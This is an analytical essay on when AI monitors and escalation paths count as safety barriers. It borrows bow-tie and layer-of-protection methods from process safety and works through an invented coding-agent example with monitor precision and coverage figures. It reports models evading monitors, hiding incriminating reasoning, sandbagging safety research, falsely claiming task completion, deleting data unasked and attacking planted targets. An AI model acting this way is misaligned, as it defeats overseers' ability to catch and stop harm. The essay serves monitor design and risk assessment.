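# When automated monitors and escalation paths count as safety barriers for AI systems

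## What is a safety barrier, and what do AI monitors and escalation paths do?

A safety barrier is a measure that can, by itself, stop a chain of events from ending in an accident, or limit the damage once control has failed. Examples include a wall around a fuel tank and a system that closes a valve when pressure gets too high. Engineers in the oil, chemical and nuclear industries keep track of these barriers, test them, and rely on them when deciding whether a plant may run.

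Developers of AI systems have begun to protect their products in a comparable way. Many of these systems now run commands, edit files and change records in live databases, as well as answering questions. To catch harmful actions, developers use automated monitors, often AI models themselves, which check what a system does and raise an alert when something looks wrong. An escalation path is the route from that alert to someone who can act on it. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers layer such measures and calls the strategy defence in depth, a term from nuclear safety. Engineers use the term more strictly than most people do, and by their standards a monitor can be useful and worth running without being a barrier.

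### The bow-tie

Engineers often draw a possible accident as a bow-tie diagram. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, set out the terms in a handbook written with the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry. The hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, such as a material, operation or activity. A threat is a specific event that could lead to a loss of control over the hazard. The top event is the moment control is lost, and the consequences are the harms that can follow.

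At a fuel depot, for instance, the hazard is the petrol in a storage tank. A delivery that continues after the tank is full is a threat. The top event is petrol leaving the tank, and the consequences include fire and explosion. A bow-tie diagram puts the top event in the middle, with a line running to it from each threat on the left and lines running from it to the consequences on the right. A level alarm, together with an operator who stops the pump, is a prevention barrier on the threat's line. A wall that contains the spilt petrol is a mitigation barrier on the right side of the diagram. *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (Cowley, Scanlon and colleagues, 2018) uses a depot of this kind as its worked example.

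CCPS requires a prevention barrier, on the left side of the bowtie diagram, to be able to stop a threat's sequence of events completely on its own. A mitigation barrier, on the right side, only has to reduce a consequence.

Whether a measure counts as prevention or mitigation depends on which event the analyst puts at the centre of the bow-tie, called the top event. Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, gives the example of a system that shuts down a process when pressure rises too far. The system is preventive if the top event is a release of oil or gas, but it only limits the consequences if the top event is the overpressure itself. McLeod and Randle (2017), in *The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management*, report a complaint among human-factors specialists that many bow-ties place the top event too far to the right, so that "prevention" begins too close to the deaths and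 losses it should avert.

### Passive and active barriers

A passive barrier, such as the wall around a tank, works by being there and needs no signal or decision. An active barrier has to do something at the right moment, and CCPS requires it to have elements that detect, decide and act. In one example from Cowley and colleagues, a pressure sensor takes a reading, a logic controller determines that the pressure is too high, and a shutdown valve closes. In another, a fire detector sounds an alarm and an operator switches on the deluge system, whose pumps, pipework and nozzles put seawater on the fire. Even a very sensitive fire detector is only a barrier element, Sklet's term for a part of the system that cannot perform the barrier's function alone.

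CCPS classifies barriers by who or what supplies the three elements, so that readers of the diagram can see when a line depends entirely on people, for example. Most of these types have a counterpart in software.

| Type of barrier | Industrial example | Counterpart for an AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive | Wall around a tank | An account that has no permission to delete data |
| Active, automatic | Sensor, controller and shutdown valve | Software that checks each command and blocks dangerous ones |
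| Active, mixed | Alarm plus operator action | A monitor's alert plus an engineer who stops the system |
| Active, human | Operator's inspection round plus action | An engineer who reads and approves every command |

The example in the passive row fits its category least well, because a permission system checks every request. But what the system allows is decided in advance, and it doesn't have to identify a request as dangerous to block it.

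### How far the word stretches

In NRC's *Defense in Depth*, Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces industry's idea of backing up one defence with another to the trench systems of the First World War. Safety staff at the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, spoke of "lines of defense", the last of which was a device that would have destroyed the reactor to save its operators. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission applied the same thinking to large power plants, arguing that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless two additional lines of defence also failed (NRC, 2016). In *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) observe that people who use the term "defence in depth" have not always defined it consistently.

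Sklet reviewed the literature and found no common definition of "barrier", although Norway's petroleum regulator already required companies to have barriers. Specialists disagreed about what would satisfy the requirement. Some definitions required only that a measure reduce the probability or consequences of an accident, while others required that it stop the accident sequence completely. One author, writing about oil wells, counted only physical objects as barriers. Sklet proposed a broad definition that includes any means, physical or not, planned to prevent, control or mitigate undesired events or accidents.

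Ten years later, the definition was still disputed. Hauge and Øien (2016), in *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry*, compared several definitions then in use and noted the objection that the regulator's version would count maintenance, training and audits as barriers. They proposed reserving the word for planned measures that take effect once something has already gone wrong.

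Sklet saw the same danger and, to address it, asked whether a measure acts directly on the accident sequence. Closing a valve does, while testing gas detectors or hiring a competent inspector only affects how well something else performs. CCPS calls these supporting measures degradation controls, and McLeod and Randle call them safeguards. In McLeod and Randle's crane example, the threat is a lift beyond the crane's capacity, and the barrier is the procedure for planning and carrying out lifts. A driver's error could defeat that procedure. A competent driver and good communications make the error less likely, but neither alone would stop an overweight lift, so they are safeguards.

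Diagrams look reassuring when they label safeguards as barriers. Cowley and colleagues show a drilling contractor's diagram with 20 prevention barriers and 32 mitigation barriers, but judge that most of the 52 were safeguards supporting a small number of actual barriers. CCPS therefore reserves the word "barrier" for measures that are effective, independent and auditable. This narrow definition is the useful one for AI because almost any monitor qualifies under the broad definitions, so the label doesn't show whether the monitor can stop anything.

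### Agents, monitors and escalation paths

An AI agent is an AI model with access to tools, so it can act on a user's behalf as well as produce text. A coding agent reads and edits a company's source code, runs programs and sometimes works on databases. A session is one run of the agent on a task, from the user's request until the agent stops, and may contain a great many actions. Many models also write out reasoning steps before they answer or act, and developers call this text the chain of thought.

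Bengio and colleagues say developers can monitor the requests that go into a model, its internal computations, its chain of thought and its outputs. For an agent, the outputs include the commands it issues. When a monitor detects something suspicious, it raises an alert.

An alert has no effect until the escalation path carries it to a person or mechanism with the authority and means to act. The path can be short, as when software immediately blocks a command that a monitor flags. It can also be long, with the alert waiting in a queue until a reviewer reads the session and phones the engineer on duty, who revokes the agent's access. The possible responses also vary widely. Bengio and colleagues mention logging, filtering or modifying harmful content, flagging abnormal activity, and triggering failsafes or human overrides. A failsafe may stop a harmful action, whereas logging only records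 it.

In engineers' terms, the monitor provides detection, and the escalation path provides the decision and the action. A monitor without an escalation path is like a fire detector without pumps, so only the two together can be credited as a safety barrier.

Much depends on whether a monitor reviews actions before or after they take effect. Some systems include a hold, which keeps an action from taking effect until something or someone has cleared it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, which reviews each of the coding agent's tool calls before the call runs and looks for destructive steps such as mass file deletion. After-the-fact review covers actions that have already taken effect. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor examines the agents' tool use and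 reasoning after sessions end and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers.

After-the-fact review can only help with the clean-up when a command does its damage in a second, which puts the review on the right of the bow-tie. But if an agent writes a security flaw into code that the company will release next week, a review that evening can still keep the flaw from reaching customers. The same monitor can therefore contribute to prevention in the second case but not the first, so calling it a barrier has no definite meaning unless the threat is specified.

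### What depends on the label

The credit a company gives to a monitor can lead it to remove another protection. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked users to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* concedes that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that a classifier would replace those prompts by default on several of its subscription plans. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change by reporting that users approved 97% of prompts and that, in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89%.

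All of these figures come from Anthropic. The 97% describes real use of Claude Code, but the 13.6% and the 89% come from a test environment in which the testers' own code was never at risk. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that the exchange probably reduces risk for ordinary work. However, a command that the classifier wrongly allows now runs without a person seeing it first, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

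A company can also use the credit to widen access. A firm that would never give an unmonitored agent access to its live database may give it to a monitored one. That may be sensible if the monitor and its escalation path can stop a harmful command. If they are only a safeguard, the firm has taken on more risk while recording an additional barrier.

Calling a measure a barrier also creates obligations, which is perhaps why the strict industries use the term sparingly. McLeod and Randle want organisations to treat every barrier as critical and to investigate any barrier failure as a potentially serious incident. They think an organisation that will not commit the time and resources to assure a measure should call it a safeguard. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, adds that having several defences does not justify continuing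 to operate a nuclear plant while one is missing. By that standard, a company whose monitor breaks down for an afternoon would have to restrict its agents until the monitor is running again, rather than rely on its remaining protections.

### An example: the coding agent and the database

In this invented example, a company runs 100,000 coding-agent sessions a day. The agent has access to the production database, which holds live customer records, because some of its routine tasks require changes there. In 10 of the day's sessions, the agent issues a command that would delete production data, for instance because it mistakes the live database for a test copy. A monitor checks every session and flags 9 of those 10, along with 1 in 100 of the harmless sessions. Its alerts go to an engineer on duty, who can stop the agent and cut off its access.

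The top event, at the center of this company's bow-tie diagram, is the moment the database begins to carry out the deletion. The hazard is the agent's power to change production data. The threat is the deletion command, which a line on the left connects to the top event. Lines on the right connect the top event to its consequences, which are the loss of customer records and the failure of a service that depends on them.

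The monitor and the path to the engineer could belong on the left-hand line, but only if the command waits while the engineer reviews it. If the command runs immediately, they belong on the right, where an early alert can shorten the outage and the company has to restore the data from backups. An account without permission to delete anything would be a passive barrier on the left. The company does not use one, arguing that a monitor watches every session.

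Other measures support these. Engineers test the monitor, and the people who read its alerts receive training. The agent's written instructions forbid it to delete production data. Sklet, following the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, would call these instructions an incorporeal barrier, a rule that has no physical presence and works only if whoever should obey it knows it. In the strict sense, they are a safeguard. They probably make deletion commands rarer, and the 10 sessions a day are the ones in which they failed.

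In one of those 10 cases, the monitor raises no alert, so no engineer reviews the command and the database executes it. The company can then recover only what is in its backups.

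## Which tests must a measure pass to count as a barrier?

Process-safety bodies have published several lists of tests for barriers, which differ in length and wording but share the same core. A barrier must be able to deal with the threat in question, and it must not depend on whatever caused the problem. Most of the lists also require that someone be able to check the barrier's condition. Most measures a company might place around a coding agent fail at least one of these tests.

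### The published lists

CCPS and the Energy Institute keep to the three tests already mentioned, effective, independent and auditable, plus the detect-decide-act rule for active barriers.

The longest list comes from layer of protection analysis (LOPA), in which engineers take one accident scenario at a time and estimate how much each protection reduces the risk. A protection counted in this estimate is called an independent protection layer. In 2015, CCPS listed seven core attributes of such layers: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. Primatech, a consultancy, explains that functionality means working under real operating conditions and stopping the accident sequence in the time required, even if other layers have failed. Integrity is how far engineers can rely on the layer to operate as expected. Access security concerns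 who can alter or disable the layer, and management of change means reviewing changes to it before anyone makes them.

*Issues In Assuring Human Controls in Layers-of-Defences Strategies* (McLeod, 2016) compares several lists of criteria. McLeod treats functionality, integrity and reliability as aspects of effectiveness, which brings the seven attributes closer to the shorter lists. He reports that IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industry, requires a protection layer to be specific to one hazardous event, independent of other layers, dependable and auditable. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, the UK's Process Safety Leadership Group decided that a barrier should be independent, effective and auditable.

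INERIS, the French institute for industrial risk, has a method called Omega 20 for barriers that rely on people. In INERIS's *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (2009), a barrier must meet three minimum criteria before the analyst rates it: independence, efficiency (whether it can fulfil its function in the conditions of use) and response time.

In the white paper that McLeod and Randle present, the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF) requires every control, including a safeguard, to have an owner, be auditable and be traceable to something in the organisation's management system. To count as a barrier, a control must also be effective, specific and independent.

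| What the analyst checks | CCPS and Energy Institute | CCPS, 2015 | IEC 61511 | Omega 20 | CIEHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can it do the job? | Effective; detect, decide, act | Functionality, integrity, reliability | Dependable | Efficiency | Effective |
| Does it work in time? | – | Part of functionality | – | Response time | – |
| Is it independent? | Independent | Independence | Independent | Independence | Independent |
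| Is it meant for this threat? | – | – | Specific | – | Specific |
| Can someone check its condition? | Auditable | Auditability | Auditable | – | Auditable |
| Who answers for it and for changes to it? | – | Access security, management of change | – | – | Owner, traceability |

A dash means the list has no separate heading for the point, though the source may still cover it elsewhere. For example, CIEHF includes timing in the performance standard it recommends for each human task.

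The lists differ in authority. CCPS and the Energy Institute published their bow-tie rules as a concept book, a format CCPS uses for techniques that are not yet accepted standard practice or that lack industry consensus. INERIS, by contrast, quotes a French decree of September 2005 under which a measure counts towards the estimated probability of an accident only if it is efficient, acts quickly enough for the events it has to control, and is tested and maintained.

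Written criteria also do not guarantee that people will apply them properly. Process Improvement Institute's *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026), which presents the views of the method's originators, estimates that engineers have probably performed several million of these analyses. It says that many abuses of the method are now ingrained across the chemical industry.

### Effective against what, and independent of what?

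A protection can work as designed and still be useless against a particular threat. McLeod describes a crew preparing a pipeline for an inspection tool. They pumped nitrogen from a truck into the launcher, the chamber from which the tool enters the pipeline. They believed the valve between the launcher and the pipeline was open, but it was closed, so pressure built up in the launcher, which was designed for at most 350 psi. The truck had a pressure trip, but it was set at 6,000 psi, too high to protect the launcher.

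The launcher's gauge, which went up to 100 psi, swung almost at once to the zero position. The crew concluded that no nitrogen was flowing and called for more, and within two minutes the pressure escaped. They had held a safety review before starting work but had not identified the risk.

The trip might well have protected equipment built for higher pressures, but it was not a barrier for the launcher, which would fail long before the trip acted. Similarly, a monitor may detect attempts to steal customer data very well and still be no barrier against an agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy.

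A test of independence must also specify what the barrier has to be independent of. Several of the lists require independence from the other protections against the same threat, which matters when a company runs more than one monitor. INERIS starts by requiring independence from the cause of the accident. If a tank overflows because its operator has fallen ill, the analyst cannot count on the same operator to stop the overflow. INERIS also gives no separate credit for people's ability to notice and correct their own slips, because it regards this as part of doing the task.

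That rules out telling the agent to re-read each command before running it, a measure that AI developers might find attractive. The instruction may well catch some errors, but an agent that believes it is working on a test copy is likely to still believe so on the second reading. INERIS does accept a check done by a different person or in a separate stage of the work, although McLeod warns that checking by colleagues is often less effective than organisations assume.

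Access security probably deserves more attention for a coding agent than for most industrial equipment, because an agent with broad access to a company's code might be able to edit its monitor's configuration. A pressure vessel cannot change the settings of its relief valve. CCPS's 2015 list explicitly includes access security, but a company using one of the shorter lists would have to remember to consider it under independence or effectiveness.

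### Does a barrier have to cut risk 100-fold?

McLeod also writes that IEC 61511 requires a protection layer to reduce risk at least 100-fold, with at least 90% availability. The monitor in the example misses one deletion command in ten, so it cannot meet the 100-fold requirement.

McLeod cites a text of the standard from 2010. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the second edition of Part 3 of the standard, replaced an edition from 2003. IEC presents this part as guidance. It labels the annex on LOPA "informative", which means that the annex explains and illustrates but does not bind the user. The annex contains a section on independent protection layers, but McLeod's "requires" is too strong a description of it. A company that wants to apply the 100-fold figure should take it from the current text of the standard, not from his paper.

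The two figures are also mismatched. If demands arrive at random times, a protection with 90% availability will be out of action for one demand in ten, so it can reduce risk only tenfold even if it works perfectly the rest of the time. A 100-fold reduction requires a probability of failure on demand (the chance that the barrier fails when needed) of no more than 1 in 100. INERIS uses the same correspondence in its rating scale.

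The two figures could be separate minimums, but then the 90% would be redundant, because a protection that cut risk 100-fold would already have to be available at least 99% of the time. The four characteristics that McLeod lists are more useful than the two numbers for deciding whether a measure is a barrier at all.

### Why detector, decision and action make one barrier

Companies often list a single piece of equipment, such as a fire pump or an emergency shutdown valve, as a barrier. Cowley and colleagues reject this because no such item can stop an accident by itself. The analyst therefore counts the sensor, controller and valve together as one barrier.

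Counting them as three would also distort the risk estimate. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that each of the three parts fails one time in ten, and that the failures are unrelated. If they were three separate barriers, the threat would get through only when all three failed together:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 time in 1,000.

In reality, the threat gets through when any one of them fails. The barrier works only if all three parts work, so its chance of failure is:

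1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.271, or about 1 time in 4.

The analyst who counted three barriers would therefore have underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of 271.

The rule also applies when people do all the work. INERIS gives the example of an operator who checks a pipe for leaks before use. The operator puts a foaming product on the pipe and blows pressurised air through it (detection), interprets any bubbles as a leak (diagnosis), and closes the pipe (action). INERIS rates each step and deducts any weaknesses from a single score for the whole barrier, so excellent detection cannot compensate for an action that nobody can perform.

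INERIS also distinguishes the safety action from later repairs. If an inspection finds that corrosion has thinned a pipe, the safety action is to shut down the installation or bypass that section. Replacing the pipe is a repair and does not count. For the coding agent, the safety action would be to block the command or cut off the agent's access. Correcting the agent's instructions afterwards may prevent the next incident, but it does not stop the current command from reaching the database.

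Barriers are easy to double count in software because the three elements often come from different suppliers or teams. A company might buy its monitor from one firm, route alerts through another firm's ticketing system and revoke access with its own tool. An architecture diagram would show three products, but they form one barrier if none of them can stop a deletion without the other two.

### Does monitoring reduce risk?

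In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on managing risks from the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They conclude that monitoring "primarily supports detection and escalation rather than direct risk reduction". They argue that its effectiveness depends on whether its signals reliably lead to appropriate and timely interventions, such as human review, access restrictions or a system rollback.

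Under the detect-decide-act rule, a monitor by itself is not a barrier because it only detects. Human review, access restriction and rollback each do a different job. Human review is a decision. Restricting access is an action, and it can prevent the top event if it happens early enough. A rollback returns the system to an earlier state after something has gone wrong. In the database example, that would put it on the right of the bow-tie. A company could therefore have a monitor that reliably triggers human review and still have no way to stop a command.

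The claim is less accurate for a monitor that triggers a response. Ziosi and colleagues include actions, such as filtering harmful content and triggering failsafes, among the goals of monitoring. When software flags a deletion command and blocks it in the same step, it reduces the risk directly. The word "monitoring" covers both this software and a program that only writes warnings to a file, so we can't tell from a statement about monitoring in general whether a company has a barrier.

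Their classification could also encourage double counting. They discuss monitoring, control mechanisms and guardrails under separate headings, and describe guardrails as the logic that triggers an intervention. These headings are sensible for organising research, but a safety team that copied them into a bow-tie might record three barriers when it had only one, made up of a monitor, a rule for responding to it and a mechanism for carrying out the response.

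### Five measures for the coding agent

The company in the example could add any of five measures to the line between the deletion command and the database, but only one of them contains all three elements.

| Measure | Detects | Decides | Acts | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log archive | No | No | No | Safeguard |
| Usage policy | No | No | No | Safeguard |
| Dashboard | In part | No | No | Safeguard |
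| Alert to someone without authority to stop the agent | Yes | In part | No | Safeguard |
| Alert joined to a hold and a named reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barrier, if reliable and maintained |

The log archive stores every command the agent has issued. It cannot recognise a dangerous command, and people will usually consult it after the damage is done. Ziosi and colleagues, citing an international guide to safety standards, note that documentation does not reduce risk directly, and the same is true of an archive. Engineers still need it to find the deletions that the monitor missed, and without it the company would struggle to audit the monitor at all.

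The usage policy tells employees which tasks they may give the agent, and forbids bulk changes to customer records. INERIS holds that an analyst can rate only the practical arrangements through which people apply a procedure, not the procedure itself. McLeod and Randle treat a lifting procedure as a barrier in their crane example, but that procedure includes carrying out the lift as well as planning it. If an employee had to submit each database task to a colleague who checked it against the policy and could refuse it, that check might be a barrier. The policy is not a barrier when it is just a document on the company intranet, and the agent can issue a deletion command even during a task that the policy permits.

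The dashboard shows whether the monitor is running and how many alerts it has raised. It can contribute to detection, since someone who happened to be watching might spot an unusual rise in alerts, but its main use is to show the condition of other measures. Cowley and colleagues caution that even a "real-time" dashboard shows a barrier's status at the last update, which may be months or years old, and that a colour code hides how close a barrier is to the next category. A green light for the monitor could mean only that it was working when somebody last tested it.

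Of the measures that fail, the fourth comes closest to being a barrier. Suppose the alerts went to a security analyst who could read the agent's session but had neither the authority nor the means to stop it. The analyst might recognise the danger within seconds but would then have to find someone who could intervene. McLeod and Randle want organisations to be able to describe what starts a human task, what the task consists of and when the person has achieved its function. The function here is to stop the deletion, which the analyst cannot do. Giving the analyst the authority and a button that cuts off access would supply what is missing, but the analyst might still act too late.

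The fifth measure adds a hold. When the monitor flags a command, the command does not run unless a named engineer examines and releases it. The monitor detects, the engineer decides, and the hold, together with the engineer's refusal, stops the command. The command must stay held by default, because if the system released it after ten minutes without an answer, there would be no barrier whenever the engineer was busy.

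The hold also changes how fast the engineer has to be. INERIS separates checks made before a dangerous activity begins from interventions once it is under way. An intervention has to be faster than the accident, while a check only has to happen before the activity starts. Without a hold, the engineer has to intervene before the records are lost, whereas with one, a slow review only delays the agent's work.

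The company must also be able to test the monitor and the hold, for instance by planting harmless commands that look like deletions. The agent must be unable to change either one. The measure also needs an owner, and McLeod and Randle expect this to be someone other than the person who performs the task. The engineer on duty reviews the commands, while a manager with a budget is responsible for keeping the monitor running and the rota filled.

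The monitor's reliability is the most doubtful point. McLeod and Randle imagine a company that counts a south-easterly wind as a barrier against a fire spreading to material stored to the south-east. The wind would work if it blew at the right moment, but nobody could rely on that. The monitor is far more reliable than the wind, but it fails to trigger the hold for one deletion command in ten, and a barrier that fails that often earns no credit on INERIS's scale. McLeod reports that some companies refuse to count any measure that relies on human performance as an independent protection layer.

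### The objection that almost nothing passes

Four of the five measures failed, and the fifth passed with conditions. A developer could reasonably object that tests this strict disqualify nearly everything AI companies do for safety.

In industry, the tests rule out many proposed barriers but usually leave some. Cowley and colleagues find that a threat's line typically keeps one to five barriers after the analyst applies the tests. Their example, for excess pressure in process equipment, has four, and they would accept a fifth if the ordinary control system and the alarm had separate instruments.

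According to CIEHF, a measure that fails the tests can still be important. McLeod and Randle call such an unassured measure a safeguard, and say nobody should rely on it as they would on a full barrier. A safeguard still needs an owner and regular checks. They also want organisations to decide which measures count as barriers before issuing a bow-tie for operational use, because a company that first draws 20 barriers and then asks which ones it can afford to maintain has already misled its staff.

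They support this with a healthcare case fairly similar to an AI monitor. A workshop examined what protects a patient who visits a family doctor for hormone replacement therapy. One of the barriers included an alert in the software that doctors use to choose a treatment. The participants identified many factors that could stop the alert from working, and found that these factors often did so in practice. McLeod and Randle think that trying to calculate the alert's reliability would have been futile. The workshop was useful because it identified which protections the practice relied on, which of them were only safeguards, and what could defeat the rest.

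This answer persuades me less on one point than its authors might like, because safeguards can add up.

The agent's written instructions are only a safeguard, but they may prevent far more deletion commands than the ten a day that still occur. A bow-tie that shows only barriers omits this effect, so a manager looking for savings might cut the work that keeps the instructions up to date. More deletion commands would then reach the monitor, which would miss one in ten of those too.

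The label still has practical consequences for the company. Without the hold, it has several safeguards between the deletion command and the database but no barrier. The company can add the hold, give the agent an account without permission to delete data, or take the agent off the live database until it has done one of the two.

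## What must a monitor be able to detect, and how is that tested?

A monitor can raise an alert about a harmful act only if the act leaves a sign, the sign reaches the monitor, and the monitor is running at the time and recognises the sign. In the example, the monitor flags nine of every ten deletion commands, but the company cannot tell from that figure why it misses the rest. If the missed commands never reached the monitor, a more capable one would not help.

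### Does the act leave a sign?

A command that deletes a table of customer records looks the same whether it goes to the live database or to a test copy. Only the database address differs, so a monitor that receives the command without the connection details cannot distinguish a routine clean-up from the loss of live customer records. The agent's chain of thought may provide further evidence of a mistake, for example if the agent writes that it is about to clear the test copy while it is connected to the live database.

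Some kinds of misconduct are much harder to detect from a model's actions alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released that September, reports that many highly destructive actions would give a monitor enough evidence without the chain of thought. But if a model deliberately does poor work on safety research, its actions look much the same as if it were unable to do better, and only its reasoning may show the difference.

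Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misconduct from what a model writes and does. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether a person can follow a model's written reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything needed to reach the model's answer. Several leading models did well on both. The test measures how models reason by default, and the researchers say it cannot replace tests on models that are trying to evade a monitor.

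OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. It sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide its reasoning inside unrelated text, so harmful tasks that require a lot of reasoning are probably still visible.

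Astra also needs to write down less of its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results appear in the system card, tested the model on competition mathematics without any written reasoning. It estimated that Astra had a 50% chance of solving problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that the estimate may be too high if Astra had met some of the problems in training. Monitorability may also fall, according to Bengio and colleagues, if developers give a model feedback on its chain of thought, because the model may learn to conceal suspicious reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra, but is still investigating.

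OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests suggested that the model misbehaves less. The company regards the model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra for serious misconduct 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. But a monitor also raises fewer flags when misconduct is harder to see, so these counts don't show how much of the drop is due to better behaviour. A test that gave both models a chance to attack a planted target is more convincing, because GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 59.6% of cases and Astra in none.

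A less informative chain of thought is a smaller risk for the company with the database, because the command and its address are enough to identify a deletion. The risk would be greater if the threat were an agent that quietly did bad work.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of an AI system's activity that reaches the monitor. In the example it is 100%. A logging fault that reduced it to 99.9% would hide 100 of the day's 100,000 sessions from the monitor. If deletion commands were spread evenly across sessions, the fault would hide about one command every 100 days. But if the fault affected only sessions that connect to the live database, those 100 sessions could contain all ten of the day's deletion commands.

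High coverage does not guarantee high recall, the share of truly harmful cases that the monitor flags. A program that received every session but never raised an alert would have perfect coverage and zero recall. Coverage only limits how high recall can be. If harmful sessions are equally common among the sessions a monitor receives and those it doesn't, a monitor that receives 99.9% of sessions and recognises 90% of the harmful ones it receives catches 0.999 × 0.9, or about 89.9%, of all harmful sessions.

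How much of a model's use is monitored depends partly on how customers connect to it. OpenAI does not apply its misalignment monitoring to Astra in one of its programming interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. In another, some requests arrive with nothing to link them to the rest of the conversation. The monitor checks each of these requests but cannot reconstruct the whole session, so it could miss harm that only becomes apparent over several steps. A company that measured coverage by counting requests would report full coverage of this second interface, even though some sessions were never checked as a whole.

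Anthropic's coverage is also partial. Roughly half of the text from agents passed through one of the company's monitors at some point, according to a review of its August 2026 risk report by the security blog ai.rud.is (2026). *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends that companies publish the monitored fraction for each type of deployment. That would be more useful than a single average, which can hide a lack of monitoring where the riskiest work happens.

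### Recall, false positives and precision

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor recognises, among sessions that reach it. Some researchers instead report the miss rate, as *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) does. A monitor with 90% recall has a 10% miss rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of alerts that concern harmful cases.

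The company's monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Most people would expect the majority of its alerts to be real. The day's figures are:

- Harmful sessions flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- Harmless sessions flagged: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- Precision: 9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

About 111 of every 112 alerts are therefore false. The monitor is rarely wrong about any given harmless session, but there are 9,999 of them for every harmful one. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) calls the failure to take this into account the base-rate fallacy. With *p* for the base rate, the share of all sessions that are harmful, the general formula is:

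precision = (recall × *p*) ÷ (recall × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*))

Even if the monitor caught all ten commands, precision would rise only to about 1%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000.

The company could raise the threshold, the score above which the monitor flags a session, but this can only reduce false positives so far. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if the monitor gives its highest possible score to 2% of harmless sessions, any threshold that still flags something will produce a false-positive rate of at least 2%.

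Despite its low precision, the monitor still raises the nine real alerts, but each alert is weak evidence, and somebody has to deal with all 1,009 of them. High precision can make a monitor look better at detecting attacks than it is. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), which evaluates detectors in simulated security operations, explains that a precision of 0.97 means that 97% of alerts concern an attack, not that analysts deal with 97% of attacks. A monitor that raised only one alert a year, correctly, would have 100% precision even if it missed every other attack.

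The same evaluation reports the recall a detector reaches before it exceeds ten false alerts a day. This measure suits a company with a fixed number of reviewers, because a false-positive rate that they can handle for 1,000 sessions may produce too many alerts for 100,000.

### What researchers have measured

In published tests, monitors ranged from nearly perfect to nearly useless, depending on what they had to find. *StepShield* (2026) tested detectors on records of agent behavior, 8.1% of which were rogue cases. An AI judge, a language model that assesses each record, flagged 95.4% of the rogue cases and 5.6% of the harmless ones. A detector that looked for fixed patterns flagged 86% of the rogue cases but also 78% of the harmless ones. Only 8.9% of its alerts were real, so a record it flagged was barely more likely to be rogue than one picked at random.

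*StepShield* reports that the AI judge's precision was 60% at a base rate of 8.1%, which the paper describes as realistic. That rate is probably far too high for ordinary use. In OpenAI's simulation, the monitor flagged Astra for serious misconduct, which includes deleting cloud data without asking the user, in about 1 in 1,600 tasks. Some of those flags may be false, and the monitor may have missed other cases, but 8.1% is more than 100 times the flagged rate. At the database company's base rate of 1 in 10,000, the judge's precision would be about 0.17%.

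Monitors do worse on unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested a guard model, which is trained to recognise unsafe behaviour, on failures unlike those in its training data. With the false-positive rate fixed at 1%, the same as in the example, its average recall was 38.8%. Adding two statistical checks for unusual text raised this to 44.8%. The monitors were built on Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

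An AI judge is not always the best detector. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared methods for detecting when agents falsely claim to have completed a task. With each method limited to flagging 10% of sessions, a simple statistical classifier found 72% of the false claims, while the strongest AI judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and according to the study, neither method is precise enough to run without human review.

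The table applies some of these rates to the database company's 100,000 sessions, 10 of them harmful. Recall and false-positive rates may change with the traffic, so the last two columns are only a rough guide.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company's monitor | 90% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 |
| AI judge in *StepShield* | 95.4% | 5.6% | 9.5 | 5,600 |
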